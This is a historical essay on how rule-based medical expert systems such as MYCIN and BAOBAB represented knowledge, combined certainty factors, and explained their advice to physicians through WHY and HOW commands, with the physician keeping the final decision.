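# Explanation and user control in rule-based clinical decision support systems

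## How rule-based medical advice programs worked, and why designers wanted them to explain themselves

A clinical decision support system is a computer program that takes in facts about a patient and returns advice on diagnosis or treatment. In a rule-based system the medical knowledge behind the advice consists of if-then statements, called rules or production rules: if certain findings hold, then draw a certain conclusion. Researchers began to write such programs for physicians in the early 1970s. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to advise on antibiotics for patients with bacterial infections. (The name is just the ending that many antibiotics share.)

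The builders of these programs wanted physicians to be able to question the advice and reject it. A physician could ask why the program needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and could turn the recommendation down. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, who began MYCIN as a medical student, collected the project's papers in a 1984 book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. In its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they include being understandable to people in their definition of an expert system, alongside solving complex problems at an expert's level and easily taking in new knowledge.

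### A consultation at the terminal

MYCIN dealt with a common hospital problem. The physician in charge of a patient often has no special training in infectious disease, as when a cardiologist's patient develops an infection after heart surgery. The laboratory may see bacteria growing in a blood sample within 12 hours, but it needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify them. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) points out that the physician often has to decide in the meantime whether to treat and with what. It also cites figures that suggest physicians were deciding badly. In a then-recent year, one American in four had received penicillin, and almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

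William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces parts of a session with the program. The physician sits at a terminal, enters the name, sex and age of a 55-year-old man, and reports that the laboratory has grown bacteria from his blood. The program corrects a typing error, "BLOD". The laboratory cannot yet name the organism but can describe it as a gram-negative rod, meaning that it is elongated and does not hold a standard purple dye. When the program asks where the organism entered the body, the physician types "GI", for the gastrointestinal tract, and adds a 6 to mark the answer as uncertain. After about fifty questions, the program lists four possible identities for the organism. After a few more, it recommends 119 mg of gentamicin into a vein every eight hours for ten days, with a note to modify the dose if the kidneys are failing.

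That was all the program did. It placed no order, and the physician remained free to prescribe something else.

The program had two main parts. The knowledge base held the rules, along with tables of medical facts such as which parts of the body are normally sterile. The inference procedure, or inference engine, was the code that decided which rule to try next and what to do with the result, and it contained almost no medical knowledge. Because the rules were separate from this code, the Stanford group could add, delete or change a rule without rewriting the program. Other parts of the system could also read the rules as data, which allowed the explanation facility to find a rule, translate it into English and print it.

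### Rules and backward chaining

Rule 036, one of the rules that van Melle printed, reads as follows, slightly reworded: if the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, and is anaerobic (grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium that lives in the gut. The program had about 200 such rules in 1975 and eventually about 500. The group intended each rule to state a single piece of medical knowledge that made sense by itself.

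Suppose the physician has reported a gram-negative rod, and the program's current goal is to establish the organism's identity. The inference procedure fetches every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including Rule 036. The rule's conditions on dye and shape hold, but the program has no information yet about the organism's relation to oxygen. Finding that becomes a new goal, with its own list of rules. If those rules determine it, the program returns to Rule 036 with the answer. If they do not, the program prints a question for the physician. If the physician does not know, the program drops Rule 036 and tries the next rule.

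In backward chaining, the program starts from a goal, finds rules that could settle it, and looks for the facts those rules need. This may mean going through further rules before it reaches a question a person can answer. In forward chaining, the program starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow from them.

The Stanford group had practical reasons for working backward. In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the 1984 book, Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that they wanted to avoid the problems of understanding free text and did not want to teach physicians a special input language. A program that asks for each fact as it needs it can work with one-word answers. Two refinements made the questioning less erratic. Instead of checking whether the organism was a particular one, such as *E. coli*, the program pursued the broader goal of identifying it,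 so questions on one topic tended to come together. It also tried every relevant rule, stopping early only if one established the answer with certainty. Davis and colleagues thought this cautious weighing of all the evidence suited clinical medicine.

Still, the method can produce questions that seem odd to the physician. In another of van Melle's transcripts, question 34 is whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to the blood culture. The answer helps the program decide whether the organism is a contaminant, which bears on whether it is causing significant disease, and that in turn bears on whether it needs treatment. Three rules therefore connect the question to anything the physician wanted to know, and the physician can't tell this from the question's wording.

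### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules, chiefly Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, seldom stated conclusions as certain. They said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how this led Buchanan and Shortliffe to attach a number to each conclusion. This number, called a certainty factor, runs from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Both facts and rules carried certainty factors, and the program read the physician's 6 in the session above as 0.6.

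To calculate how strongly a rule supports its conclusion, the program multiplies the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. If the dye and the shape are certain but the certainty that the organism is anaerobic is only 0.8, Rule 036 supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. Davis and colleagues printed one that also points to *Bacteroides*, with a factor of 0.7: it applies if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract. When two factors x and y are both positive, the program combines them as

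x + y(1 - x).

If every condition of both rules is certain, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 - 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88. Rule 036 falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the other rule closes seven tenths of that gap. The order makes no difference, since 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 is also 0.88. With the doubts included, Rule 036 contributes 0.48, as above. The physician is only 0.6 sure about the gastrointestinal tract, so the other rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Together they give 0.48 + 0.42 × 0.52, or about 0.70.

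The program also skipped any rule whose conditions came to 0.2 or less, and it treated a conclusion between -0.2 and 0.2 as still unknown. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe this cut-off as a practical device that kept the program from repeatedly questioning the physician in pursuit of very weak evidence.

Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. At first the program totalled the evidence on each side and subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring the total to 0.999, but a single rule against, at 0.8, would reduce it to 0.199, just under the cut-off. Van Melle's revision, in use from about 1977, adds the positive and negative factors and divides the result by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. The same case then gives 0.199/0.2, or roughly 0.99.

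Certainty factors look like probabilities but are not. In one of van Melle's transcripts, the program gives *E. coli* 0.74 and *Bacteroides* 0.7 as identities of the same organism, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers cannot total more than 1. Many weak rules also add up quickly, so that ten rules worth 0.2 each come to 0.89. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, David Heckerman later showed that the original definition of the numbers was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended a method with a firm basis in probability theory. The Stanford group knew of several of these limits by 1976 but kept the scheme, largely because the program made good decisions anyway.

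For a physician trying to judge the advice, I suspect the more serious difficulty is a different one, which Buchanan and Shortliffe also acknowledge.

A single factor could combine how likely a conclusion was, how dangerous it would be to overlook it, and how unsure the expert felt about the rule. The bacterium *Pseudomonas* got extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, although other organisms infect burns too. A physician who saw the number beside such a rule could not tell which of these it reflected.

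### Why a program should give its reasons

An early and influential argument for explanation came from G. Anthony Gorry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He belonged to a group whose program gave advice on acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. The program used decision analysis, which picks the action with the best expected result, given the probability and value of each possible outcome. It made good decisions, but Gorry (1973) argued in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* that formal models of this kind had limits and that complex clinical problems called for new approaches.

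Buchanan and Shortliffe quote him at length in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* and call his paper a landmark. He held that decision analysis works well once someone has reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice among actions, but that it cannot be the whole basis of a program that assists clinicians in cases of renal disease. He saw more promise in the symbolic methods of artificial intelligence and named explanation as one of three problems that remained unsolved. To use and improve a program directly, experts must be able to find what is wrong with it. The program must therefore set out the steps of its deduction and the facts it used, in terms a physician understands, "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary." The user must also be able to find out easily what knowledge the program contains about a given subject.

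Gorry wanted explanations for an expert who would repair the program. The Stanford group read him and felt intuitively that the physicians who would eventually consult the program needed explanations too. This extension is larger than it looks, because an expert reviewing a rule already knows the field and can spot a bad step on sight. Physicians who consult a program about an infection may be doing so because they lack that knowledge, and they may need to learn from the explanation before they can judge it.

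At Stanford, the experts' need to see the steps had already helped determine the form of the knowledge base. The group first tried a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, but had trouble fitting the medical knowledge into it. Asking Cohen and Axline to tell everything they knew did not work. Discussing difficult patients worked better, because the experts would then justify particular questions or decisions, and the programmers could turn what they said into rules. The experts could read the rules back, criticise them, and see what happened when the program chained them together. Davis and colleagues add that the program had to explain itself coherently and not be a "black box", and they call this perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method.

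### Seven requirements for an acceptable program

Shortliffe and his colleagues published a list of conditions for a consultation program in 1974, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* restates it. In paraphrase:

1. The program should be useful. It should meet a well-documented clinical need, ideally one with which physicians have asked for help.
2. It should be usable: fast, accessible, and simple for someone new to computers.
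3. It should be educational when appropriate, giving physicians access to its knowledge in a form they can learn from.
4. It should explain its advice, with enough information about its reasoning for the user to decide whether to follow the recommendation.
5. It should answer simple questions, so that a physician can ask for the justification of a particular inference, preferably in ordinary language.
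6. It should be able to learn new knowledge, either from people or from experience with cases.
7. Its knowledge should be easy to modify, ideally without changes to the program code.

Under the fourth requirement, an explanation is good enough if it lets the physician decide whether to accept or reject the program's advice. US law on medical software later took up a similar idea. The sixth and seventh requirements complement the fourth, because showing an expert a faulty rule is of little use if nobody can easily change it.

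Buchanan and Shortliffe report that physicians "had tended to reject" earlier decision aids unless these were accessible, easy to use, forgiving of small typing errors, reliable, and fast enough to save time. They add that physicians "seemed to prefer" a tool to an all-knowing machine that states its conclusions "as dogma without justifying them". They offer this second point as an impression of what physicians preferred, not as a reason physicians had rejected earlier programs.

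The group had also noticed that teaching programs for medical students tended to last longer than consultation programs. They thought this might be because students practised on imaginary patients, whereas consultation programs were used for real ones, which created responsibilities toward the physician. They expected physicians to want advice mostly in unusual cases, often with an acutely ill patient, when nobody has time to experiment with an unfinished program.

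### The consultant and the treating physician

MYCIN's designers first discussed a program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and flag inappropriate ones, similar to MEDIPHOR, a system Cohen had been working on that warned of drug interactions. They soon saw that the monitor would need expertise in choosing antibiotics before it could identify poor choices. It would also have needed data from three separate Stanford computers. A program that took its data from a physician at a terminal avoided that difficulty, and they began to model it on the hospital's infectious disease consultants.

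A human consultant is a specialist whom the treating physician calls in on a difficult case. The specialist asks about the patient, gives an opinion and, if the physician wants them, the reasons for it. The physician may decline the advice. The Stanford group compared its program to a consultant and adopted the same division of authority. Davis and colleagues therefore describe the program as a tool to support the physician's reasoning, not replace it.

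Buchanan and Shortliffe argue that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of what they do, so they must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes need persuading that it is. A physician who accepts a recommended drug and dose without the reasoning has handed over the interpretation of the findings, for which he or she is answerable. This differs from the everyday practice of acting on a laboratory result without knowing how the analyser works, because the result is one finding among several that the physician still has to interpret.

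Unlike a human specialist, who can examine the patient and may notice something nobody thought to mention, MYCIN had only what the physician typed. A mistaken answer would go straight into its reasoning. This was another reason, besides doubts about the rules, to show the physician which facts a conclusion depended on.

### Five reasons, and whom they serve

In 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe listed five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

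Explanations help builders debug a knowledge base, which they assemble piece by piece, by showing them what each addition does. They also help builders understand the knowledge well enough to maintain it and users understand it well enough to use it sensibly. Education seems to be for the user, but Buchanan and Shortliffe's argument for it is partly about uptake, since users who feel they have learned something are likely to use the program again.

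Acceptance and persuasion more directly serve the people promoting the system. Acceptance, in their account, means convincing potential users and managers that the program's conclusions are reasonable. People who follow its reasoning on several test cases and find it sensible will be more likely to trust it on new ones. Persuasion means convincing the physician of the program's conclusion in a particular case. This matters to the physician too, because sound advice doesn't help the patient if the physician isn't convinced by it.

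These purposes can conflict when the program is wrong. An explanation meant to persuade succeeds if the physician follows the advice, but one that meets the fourth requirement of 1974 should show the physician the faulty step and so lead them to reject the advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe do not discuss this conflict. They treat all five reasons as calling for much the same thing, a view into the knowledge base and the line of reasoning. That is plausible as long as the view is accurate and the physician has the time and knowledge to use it. Because the purposes can conflict, how often physicians accept a program's advice is not enough to judge its explanations.

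### Two accounts of how explanation came in

The 1984 book gives two accounts of where the idea of explanation came from. In chapter 17, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that it would be misleading to call explanation "a primary focus in the original conception". They say the idea grew gradually and that they could no longer recall when anyone first put it into words. In chapter 18, *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues, including Shortliffe, state that the explanation system was part of the original design, meant to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive". Chapter 18 revises a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, so its account may date from closer to the events.

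Shortliffe added his first explanation command, RULE, to help with debugging. It displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings the group realised that seeing the same rule in English would give a physician some idea of why the program had asked its question. This was still the only explanation facility when the first journal article on MYCIN went to press in 1973. In October of that year, about a year and a half into the work, the group's first grant application listed "interactive explanation capabilities" as one of the project's three components, along with the consultation program and a way for experts to teach it new rules.

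Explanation was therefore a stated aim by late 1973, and it was there from the start if the grant application counts as the original design. Chapter 17 seems the better guide to the months before that, because it is specific about the order of events and its writers claim less foresight than they might have. According to the chapter, a programmer's tool came first, and concern about physicians' acceptance then gave the group a reason to develop it into the later WHY and HOW commands.

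At this stage, the case for explanation rested on informed guesswork. Buchanan and Shortliffe openly write that MYCIN's early design responded to what they thought physicians wanted, based largely on "our own intuitions and observations" about what had held earlier programs back. Some of the observations came from people using the program as it developed. For example, after physicians complained that its questions did not follow the order they were used to, the group added a standard set of opening questions for each new culture or organism. However, they had no comparable evidence that explanations would make physicians accept a program. The explanation features were highly polished by late 1976, but the group's formal survey of physicians' attitudes was still under way in 1980.

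## MYCIN: answering WHY and HOW

In the 1973 version of MYCIN, every question came from a rule the program was trying at that moment, so Shortliffe's RULE command could explain a question by printing that rule in English. The group attached a short phrase to each function in the rules and to each clinical parameter, its term for an attribute such as the site of a culture or the identity of an organism. A translation routine then assembled the phrases into sentences.

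But a single rule is often a poor answer, and Davis and colleagues describe two problems with it. First, some rules are close to definitions and give the physician almost no information. In one of their printed sessions, the program asks how many blood cultures grew *E. coli*, and a rule behind the question merely states when an infection definitely counts as "secondary" bacteremia. Second, the physician can't see from a rule alone which goal the program was working on or why it needed the result.

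Randall Davis tackled both when he joined the project. He replaced RULE with a WHY command, which starts from the question on the screen and moves up toward the program's main goal. A physician can repeat it to follow the chain of rules to the top. A second command, HOW, moves down the chain and shows how the program reached a conclusion, or how it will try to reach one.

To handle uninformative rules, the group scored each rule as -log(CF), a measure loosely based on information theory, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definitional rule has a CF of 1 and scores 0, while a rule with a CF of 0.5 scores between six and seven times as much as one with a CF of 0.9. A physician could put a number after WHY to take a longer step through the reasoning. For example, WHY 3 covered about a third of the total score between the current goal and the top goal. Davis and colleagues found this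 approach useful but admit that it has no formal justification, since certainty factors are not probabilities, and that a better measure would allow for what the questioner already knows. The measure also gives the highest scores to the weakest rules, which usually matter least to the conclusion.

Meanwhile Shortliffe had written code that let physicians type questions in English after the program gave its advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes his aims as modest. He had taken a course in computational linguistics and realised that he could not treat the problem thoroughly in one part of a dissertation. Kenneth Colby, whose program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient in conversation, persuaded him that searching for keywords would be enough, because the vocabulary of infectious disease is small. Carli Scott expanded this question answerer for her master's degree, with help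 from William Clancey, then a doctoral student.

By October 1975 the explanation program took up about 10K of the computer's memory and the question answerer 15K. The consultation program took 50K, and the rules only 8K.

### Rules that other programs could read

Scott and colleagues counted about 400 rules in 1977, all built from a stock of 60 primitives. A primitive is a small function that does one kind of job, such as testing whether a parameter has a certain value. Rule 009 shows how they fit together. In LISP, its first condition is

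(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)

SAME is the test, CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering, GRAM is the parameter, and GRAMNEG is the value. In English this becomes "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The second condition also uses SAME, to test whether the organism is a coccus (round). If both conditions hold, another primitive, CONCLUDE, records that the organism is *Neisseria*. The code gives the strength of the conclusion as 800, which the translator prints as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". In the published examples, it describes 0.1 and 0.2 as "weakly suggestive", 0.5 to 0.7 as "suggestive", 0.8 and 0.9 as "strongly suggestive", and 1 as "definite".

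Each primitive has a translation template, an English pattern with blanks for the function's arguments. It also has a template that lists the arguments in order, which other parts of the system use to find particular arguments in a rule. If a physician asks which rules can identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the question answerer fetches the stored list of rules that draw conclusions about identity. It then uses the template for CONCLUDE to locate the value in each rule and keeps the rules where that value is *Neisseria*.

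With templates, the program executes a rule and prints its explanation from the same code. The group could instead have written a separate English description of every rule, but each new rule would then have needed its own description, and someone could easily have changed a rule and forgotten to update the description.

### The history tree

The templates let the facility read rules, but it also needed a record of what happened in a particular consultation. MYCIN's control functions built this record, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree, as they ran. Each node represented a goal and recorded whether the program asked the physician, which rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed. When a rule led to a new goal, that goal's node went below the rule.

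Part of the tree for the published example looks like this:

- Goal: the identity of organism 1. Asked in question 7. Rules tried include Rule 009 (failed) and Rule 003 (succeeded).
  - Goal: its gram stain. Asked in question 11. No rules.
  - Goal: its category. Rules tried include Rule 037 (succeeded).
    - Goal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired. Asked in question 15. No rules.

The identity goal has both a question and rules because MYCIN first asked the physician for facts that a laboratory might already have reported, and used rules to infer them only if the physician could not answer. The published diagram wrongly shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, which requires a gram-negative organism. This organism was gram-negative, so that condition was met. The rule failed on its second condition, which requires a round organism, because this one was a rod.

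### Question 15, step by step

Question 15 asks whether the patient's illness is a hospital-acquired infection. The physician types WHY.

The program first restates the question as a request to know why it matters whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. "Why" can mean several things, and the restatement shows the physician how the program interpreted the question. The program then prints its immediate goal, to determine the organism's category (the family of bacteria it belongs to).

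Rule 037 comes next, with its conditions split into two groups. Three are already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The fourth, that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, is still open. If it is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. According to the final line, the same rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

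All of this information comes from one step up the tree. The node for question 15 sits below Rule 037, and Rule 037 belongs to the category goal. To sort the conditions, the facility uses the templates to find the parameter in each one, then checks whether the program has already tried to determine it. If so, the facility can safely test the condition; otherwise, the condition is open. Without this check, testing a condition could start a new search, and the physician would get more questions in the middle of an explanation.

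The physician can now see what an answer would do. "No" lets Rule 037 go ahead and "yes" blocks it.

If the user asks WHY a second time, the facility moves up another step, from the category goal to Rule 003 and the identity goal above it, and prints that the program needs the category to determine the organism's identity. The program has already established one condition of Rule 003, that the blood culture came from a sterile source. It still has to establish that the organism matches at least one member of its category in its relation to oxygen and its conformation (how its cells group together). If it does, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) for each member that matches.

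The program numbers every statement it prints so the physician can refer back to it. The physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established the third condition in the first answer, that the organism is facultative. The facility goes down to the node for that parameter, which the published diagram omits, and lists the rules that supplied its value. Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, and the program took facultative as established.

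The physician can type HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain. The tree has no rules at that node, only question 11, so MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the question's number. A chain of HOW commands ends at something the physician typed or at a fact the program had from the start, so the physician can trace a strange conclusion back to a mistyped answer.

A physician could easily miss the uncertainty in the first answer. It lists the gram stain and the relation to oxygen together as "already established", but the second had a certainty of only 0.8. If the physician answers question 15 with a firm "no", the lowest certainty among the conditions is 0.8, so Rule 037 supports Enterobacteriaceae with a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. WHY prints 0.8, which is the strength the rule would have if all its conditions were certain. To find the difference, the physician has to think to ask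 HOW 1.3 and then do the multiplication.

### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW belong to what the group called the reasoning status checker, which answers questions about what the program is doing during a consultation. The general question answerer has a wider range, taking typed questions about the program's medical knowledge ("Is blood a sterile site?") and about a particular case ("How did you use the oxygen result for organism 1?").

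MYCIN's question answerer can interpret very little English. Scott and colleagues describe its techniques as crude and heavily dependent on the specialised vocabulary. In one of their examples, "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?", the question answerer first looks up each word in a dictionary of about 1,400 words, which replaces synonyms with a standard term, so "decide" becomes "conclude". If a word is missing, it looks up the word's root, and if that fails, it leaves the word unchanged.

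It then compares the result with about 50 patterns to decide what type of question this is. Here the pattern "when do you conclude" marks a request for rules. The question doesn't name a particular organism, such as ORGANISM-1, so it must be about the program's general knowledge.

Next, the question answerer identifies which parameters the question concerns. Dictionary entries link words to parameters, and a scoring scheme ranks the links. In this example, the parameter for being a contaminant scores 4 and three others score 1 each, so the program keeps the first. It then finds the ten rules that conclude whether an organism is a contaminant, prints their numbers, and offers to show any of them. Rule 006, for instance, concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that an organism is a contaminant if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is definitely one of three named kinds.

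A specialist, the group's name for a routine that answers one type of question, carries out the last step. The specialist for rule requests can also use summaries, which the system generated automatically by comparing rules. When a physician asks how the program decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, the answer begins with the generalisation that the five relevant rules mostly use the culture site, gram stain and shape, and that gram stain and shape tend to appear together. This gives the physician some idea of the general approach before any single rule appears.

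Other specialists use the history tree. One published question is how the program knows that organism 1 is *E. coli*. The answer lists three rules with the running total after each, which are 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. It also shows that the physician had suggested *E. coli* in question 9 with a certainty of 0.3. The total seems to include that 0.3, without which the rules would have reached only about 0.63. If so, a physician who took 0.74 as an independent second opinion would be counting their own guess twice. The answer contains the information needed to notice this but doesn't point it out.

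### Why the program did not conclude something

A physician who disagrees with a consultant often wants to know why the consultant ruled something out. This question is harder for a program to answer because nothing happened that it could report. MYCIN found every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion and looked up what had stopped each one.

In the published example, the physician asks why the program ruled out *Streptococcus* for organism 1. Only Rule 033 could have concluded that the organism was *Streptococcus*. When the physician enters the rule's number, the program reports that it never tried the rule because the second condition, that the organism is a coccus, was already known to be false. The physician then asks why the organism isn't a coccus, and the program answers that it is definitely a rod, which excludes the other shapes.

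The same approach explains why the program never looked into something. In one exchange, the physician asks whether the program obtained the patient's complete blood count, a routine test that includes the number of white cells. It did not, because only Rule 109 would have used the count. That rule helps decide whether an organism is a contaminant, which the program never needed to determine for this one. The physician asks why not and gets a list of six rules that would have needed the information. The physician chooses one, Rule 159, and learns that it failed because the program had not identified the organism as a possible *Corynebacterium* of a particular kind.

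It takes several questions to reach this answer, and it may not satisfy a physician who thinks a white cell count always matters in an infection. But the physician does learn that the program used the test for only one purpose.

A rule could also fail because it would have made the reasoning circular. One answer explained why the program had not run Rule 112 for this reason. To identify the organism, the program tried Rule 021, which needed an earlier organism that might be the same one. Looking for that earlier organism led to Rule 005, which needed the organism's relation to oxygen. That led to Rule 031, which needed its category, and then to Rule 112, which needed the identity the program was already trying to find.

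The specialists could also answer some questions that rested on a mistaken premise. If a physician asked why the program did *not* think an organism was *E. coli* when it had in fact concluded that it was, the answer explained how the program had reached that conclusion. But the specialists could not combine facts, so a physician who wanted to know whether two organisms had the same identity had to ask about each one and compare the answers.

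### Where the answers fell short

In 1979 and 1980 the Stanford group held a series of small seminars on explanation and examined several cases in which MYCIN had answered badly. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports three causes of the bad answers.

One limitation was that the program had "no sense of dialogue". Each question had to be complete in itself, because the question answerer could not use the physician's earlier questions. Wallis and Shortliffe put this less strongly and credit MYCIN with a limited ability to adjust a response to the topic under discussion. The WHY and HOW commands did keep some context, since a second WHY continued from the first and HOW 1.3 referred to an earlier answer. But the question answerer required the organism's name, so it could not answer a question like "And what about the other organism?"

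MYCIN could also misunderstand what the physician wanted to know. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew, what information was available about the patient, and what had come up before. Restating a WHY question let the physician see a misunderstanding but didn't correct it. MYCIN also gave specialists and students the same answers. Jerry Wallis began a prototype in 1980 to address this. It used ratings of the complexity of rules and concepts, and of the importance of concepts, to fit a chain of causes to the user's level of expertise.

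MYCIN's most serious gap was that it could not explain why a rule was true. It lacked support knowledge, the causal or factual reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that recommends the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, a drug from another class. The two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, but the rule doesn't include this fact. A specialist would already know it, but a physician who didn't would see no reason for the second drug.

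Rule 037 has the same gap. The physician learns that the program will favour Enterobacteriaceae if the infection began outside hospital, but not why this matters. Presumably it matters because other gram-negative rods are more common in hospitals. Asking WHY again doesn't help, because it brings up the next goal, identifying the organism, rather than the medical basis of the rule. The physician may well have wanted a reason to believe the rule, but WHY only explains what the program needs the information for.

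A more puzzling rule, printed by Davis and colleagues, concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that a culture came from a sterile source if, among other things, "it is not known whether care was taken in collecting the culture". Read literally, the rule treats a lack of information as evidence that the source was sterile. The expert probably meant that one should assume proper care unless told otherwise, which is a reasonable policy, but the translation doesn't make this clear.

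The English could also be hard to follow. The open condition in Rule 003 requires that organisms "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". Davis and colleagues concede that the purpose of a few rules was unclear to an inexperienced user even in translation, and that some rules had awkwardly long lists of conditions. They also wrote a few rules of the form "for each organism such that...", which did not really fit the standard pattern, and they call the explanations of these rules somewhat murky.

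### In what sense the trace is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes the reasoning that produced the result. People often give reasons for a decision that they thought of afterwards, and a program could do the same if its explanations came from a separate stock of plausible text. MYCIN's trace explanations mostly avoided this because they translated the rule code the program had run and used a record, made at the time, of what had succeeded or failed. A mistake in Rule 037 would therefore have appeared in the answer to WHY.

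The explanation facility could read the rules, but not the inference procedure that chose and applied them. The programmers wrote their own understanding of that procedure into the specialists, so a change to the procedure could make an explanation wrong until someone updated the specialist as well. When a physician asked how the program *would* determine something, there was no record to consult, so special-purpose code simulated what the consultation program would do.

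Two published examples of Rule 037 may be inconsistent. The answer to question 15 lists four conditions, beginning with the gram stain. In another exchange, the rule fails on its first condition, that the organism's category is *not* known. The examples may come from different versions of the rules, or the WHY answer may have omitted a condition that seemed trivial, but the sources don't show which.

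The trace also showed only what the rules made explicit. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that the order of a rule's conditions sometimes mattered a great deal, and that some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. These rules looked like any others on the screen, so an accurate printout of one could still leave out why its author had arranged it that way.

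Davis and colleagues knew they were assuming that a summary of what the program had done would be a reasonable explanation. They thought this would be difficult to prove but gave reasons for believing it. The rules came from physicians trying to state their own knowledge, so the steps should be of a size that other physicians could follow. Reasoning from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" is also familiar to everyone. A program based on statistics, by comparison, could show only a disease, a list of symptoms and some probabilities, and it would have trouble explaining itself halfway through the calculation.

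These are sensible arguments about whether people can *follow* the trace. Davis and colleagues' evidence is that asking the system what it had done had become easier than working through the code by hand. That is a good test of a debugging tool, but it doesn't show that a physician could judge the advice any better.

A faithful trace can still contain a medically unsound rule. Suppose the expert behind Rule 037 had been wrong about hospital infections, or had been right in 1974 but new strains of bacteria had since made the rule inaccurate. The program would apply, record and print the rule correctly, but the conclusion would still be bad. A specialist might notice, but the trace gave other physicians little to check the rule against. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argues that the associations in the rules are condensed from underlying models of disease and can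 be justified only by appeal to those models. MYCIN's rules did not contain the models, so a trace could not show them.

Clancey recalled that in 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

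## MYCIN: what the physician could steer, challenge and correct

In a MYCIN consultation, the program determined what came up next. The physician could answer a question, reply that the answer was unknown, or interrupt with WHY or HOW, but could not volunteer a new fact, even the most important one, until the program asked about it.

MYCIN did not always ask about a relevant finding. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives the example of a rule linking a certain kind of skin lesion to *Pseudomonas*. Asking about such lesions in every case would have seemed fussy, so the group made the rule apply only when other evidence already pointed to *Pseudomonas*. As a result, if a patient had the lesions but no other sign of *Pseudomonas*, the physician had no way to report them.

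The program used backward chaining, so it led the dialogue and the physician gave short answers. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the 1984 book, concedes that this was "suboptimal" for the user. It also notes the irony that the group had chosen this approach to spare physicians the annoyance of being misunderstood.

The standard opening questions were a partial remedy. As soon as a culture came up, the program asked about its site, timing and method of collection, although this occasionally meant asking a question that no rule needed. The group also let physicians copy several related results from a patient's record into a table at once. If a physician had already identified an organism, the program filled in its gram stain and shape without asking. These changes made the questions more familiar and less repetitive, but the program still decided what to ask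 about.

### BAOBAB: letting the physician go first

Alain Bonnet, a postdoctoral fellow from France who visited the group in the mid-1970s, tried to let the physician start by typing a summary of the case. His program, BAOBAB, turned the summary into facts that MYCIN could use in its consultation. Physicians write these summaries in a fairly fixed order, which BAOBAB used to help interpret them (Bonnet, 1979, *Understanding Medical Jargon as if It Were a Natural Language*).

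BAOBAB had a schema, a kind of form with slots to fill, for each topic that usually appears in a summary. The schema for describing the patient had slots for name, age, sex, race, weight and height, some of them marked as required. When the text moved on to symptoms, the program left that schema and prompted for any required information that was still missing.

Bonnet's *Strategies for Understanding Structured English* gives a short example. The physician types that the patient is a 26-year-old male and then that he had respiratory-tract symptoms five days ago, and the program asks for his name. When the physician mentions malaise a couple of days before admission, the program asks for the admission date and works out that the malaise began five days ago. After each exchange it prints what it has understood, so the physician can catch mistakes. The printed version of the respiratory symptoms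 leaves out when they occurred, which may be a mistake.

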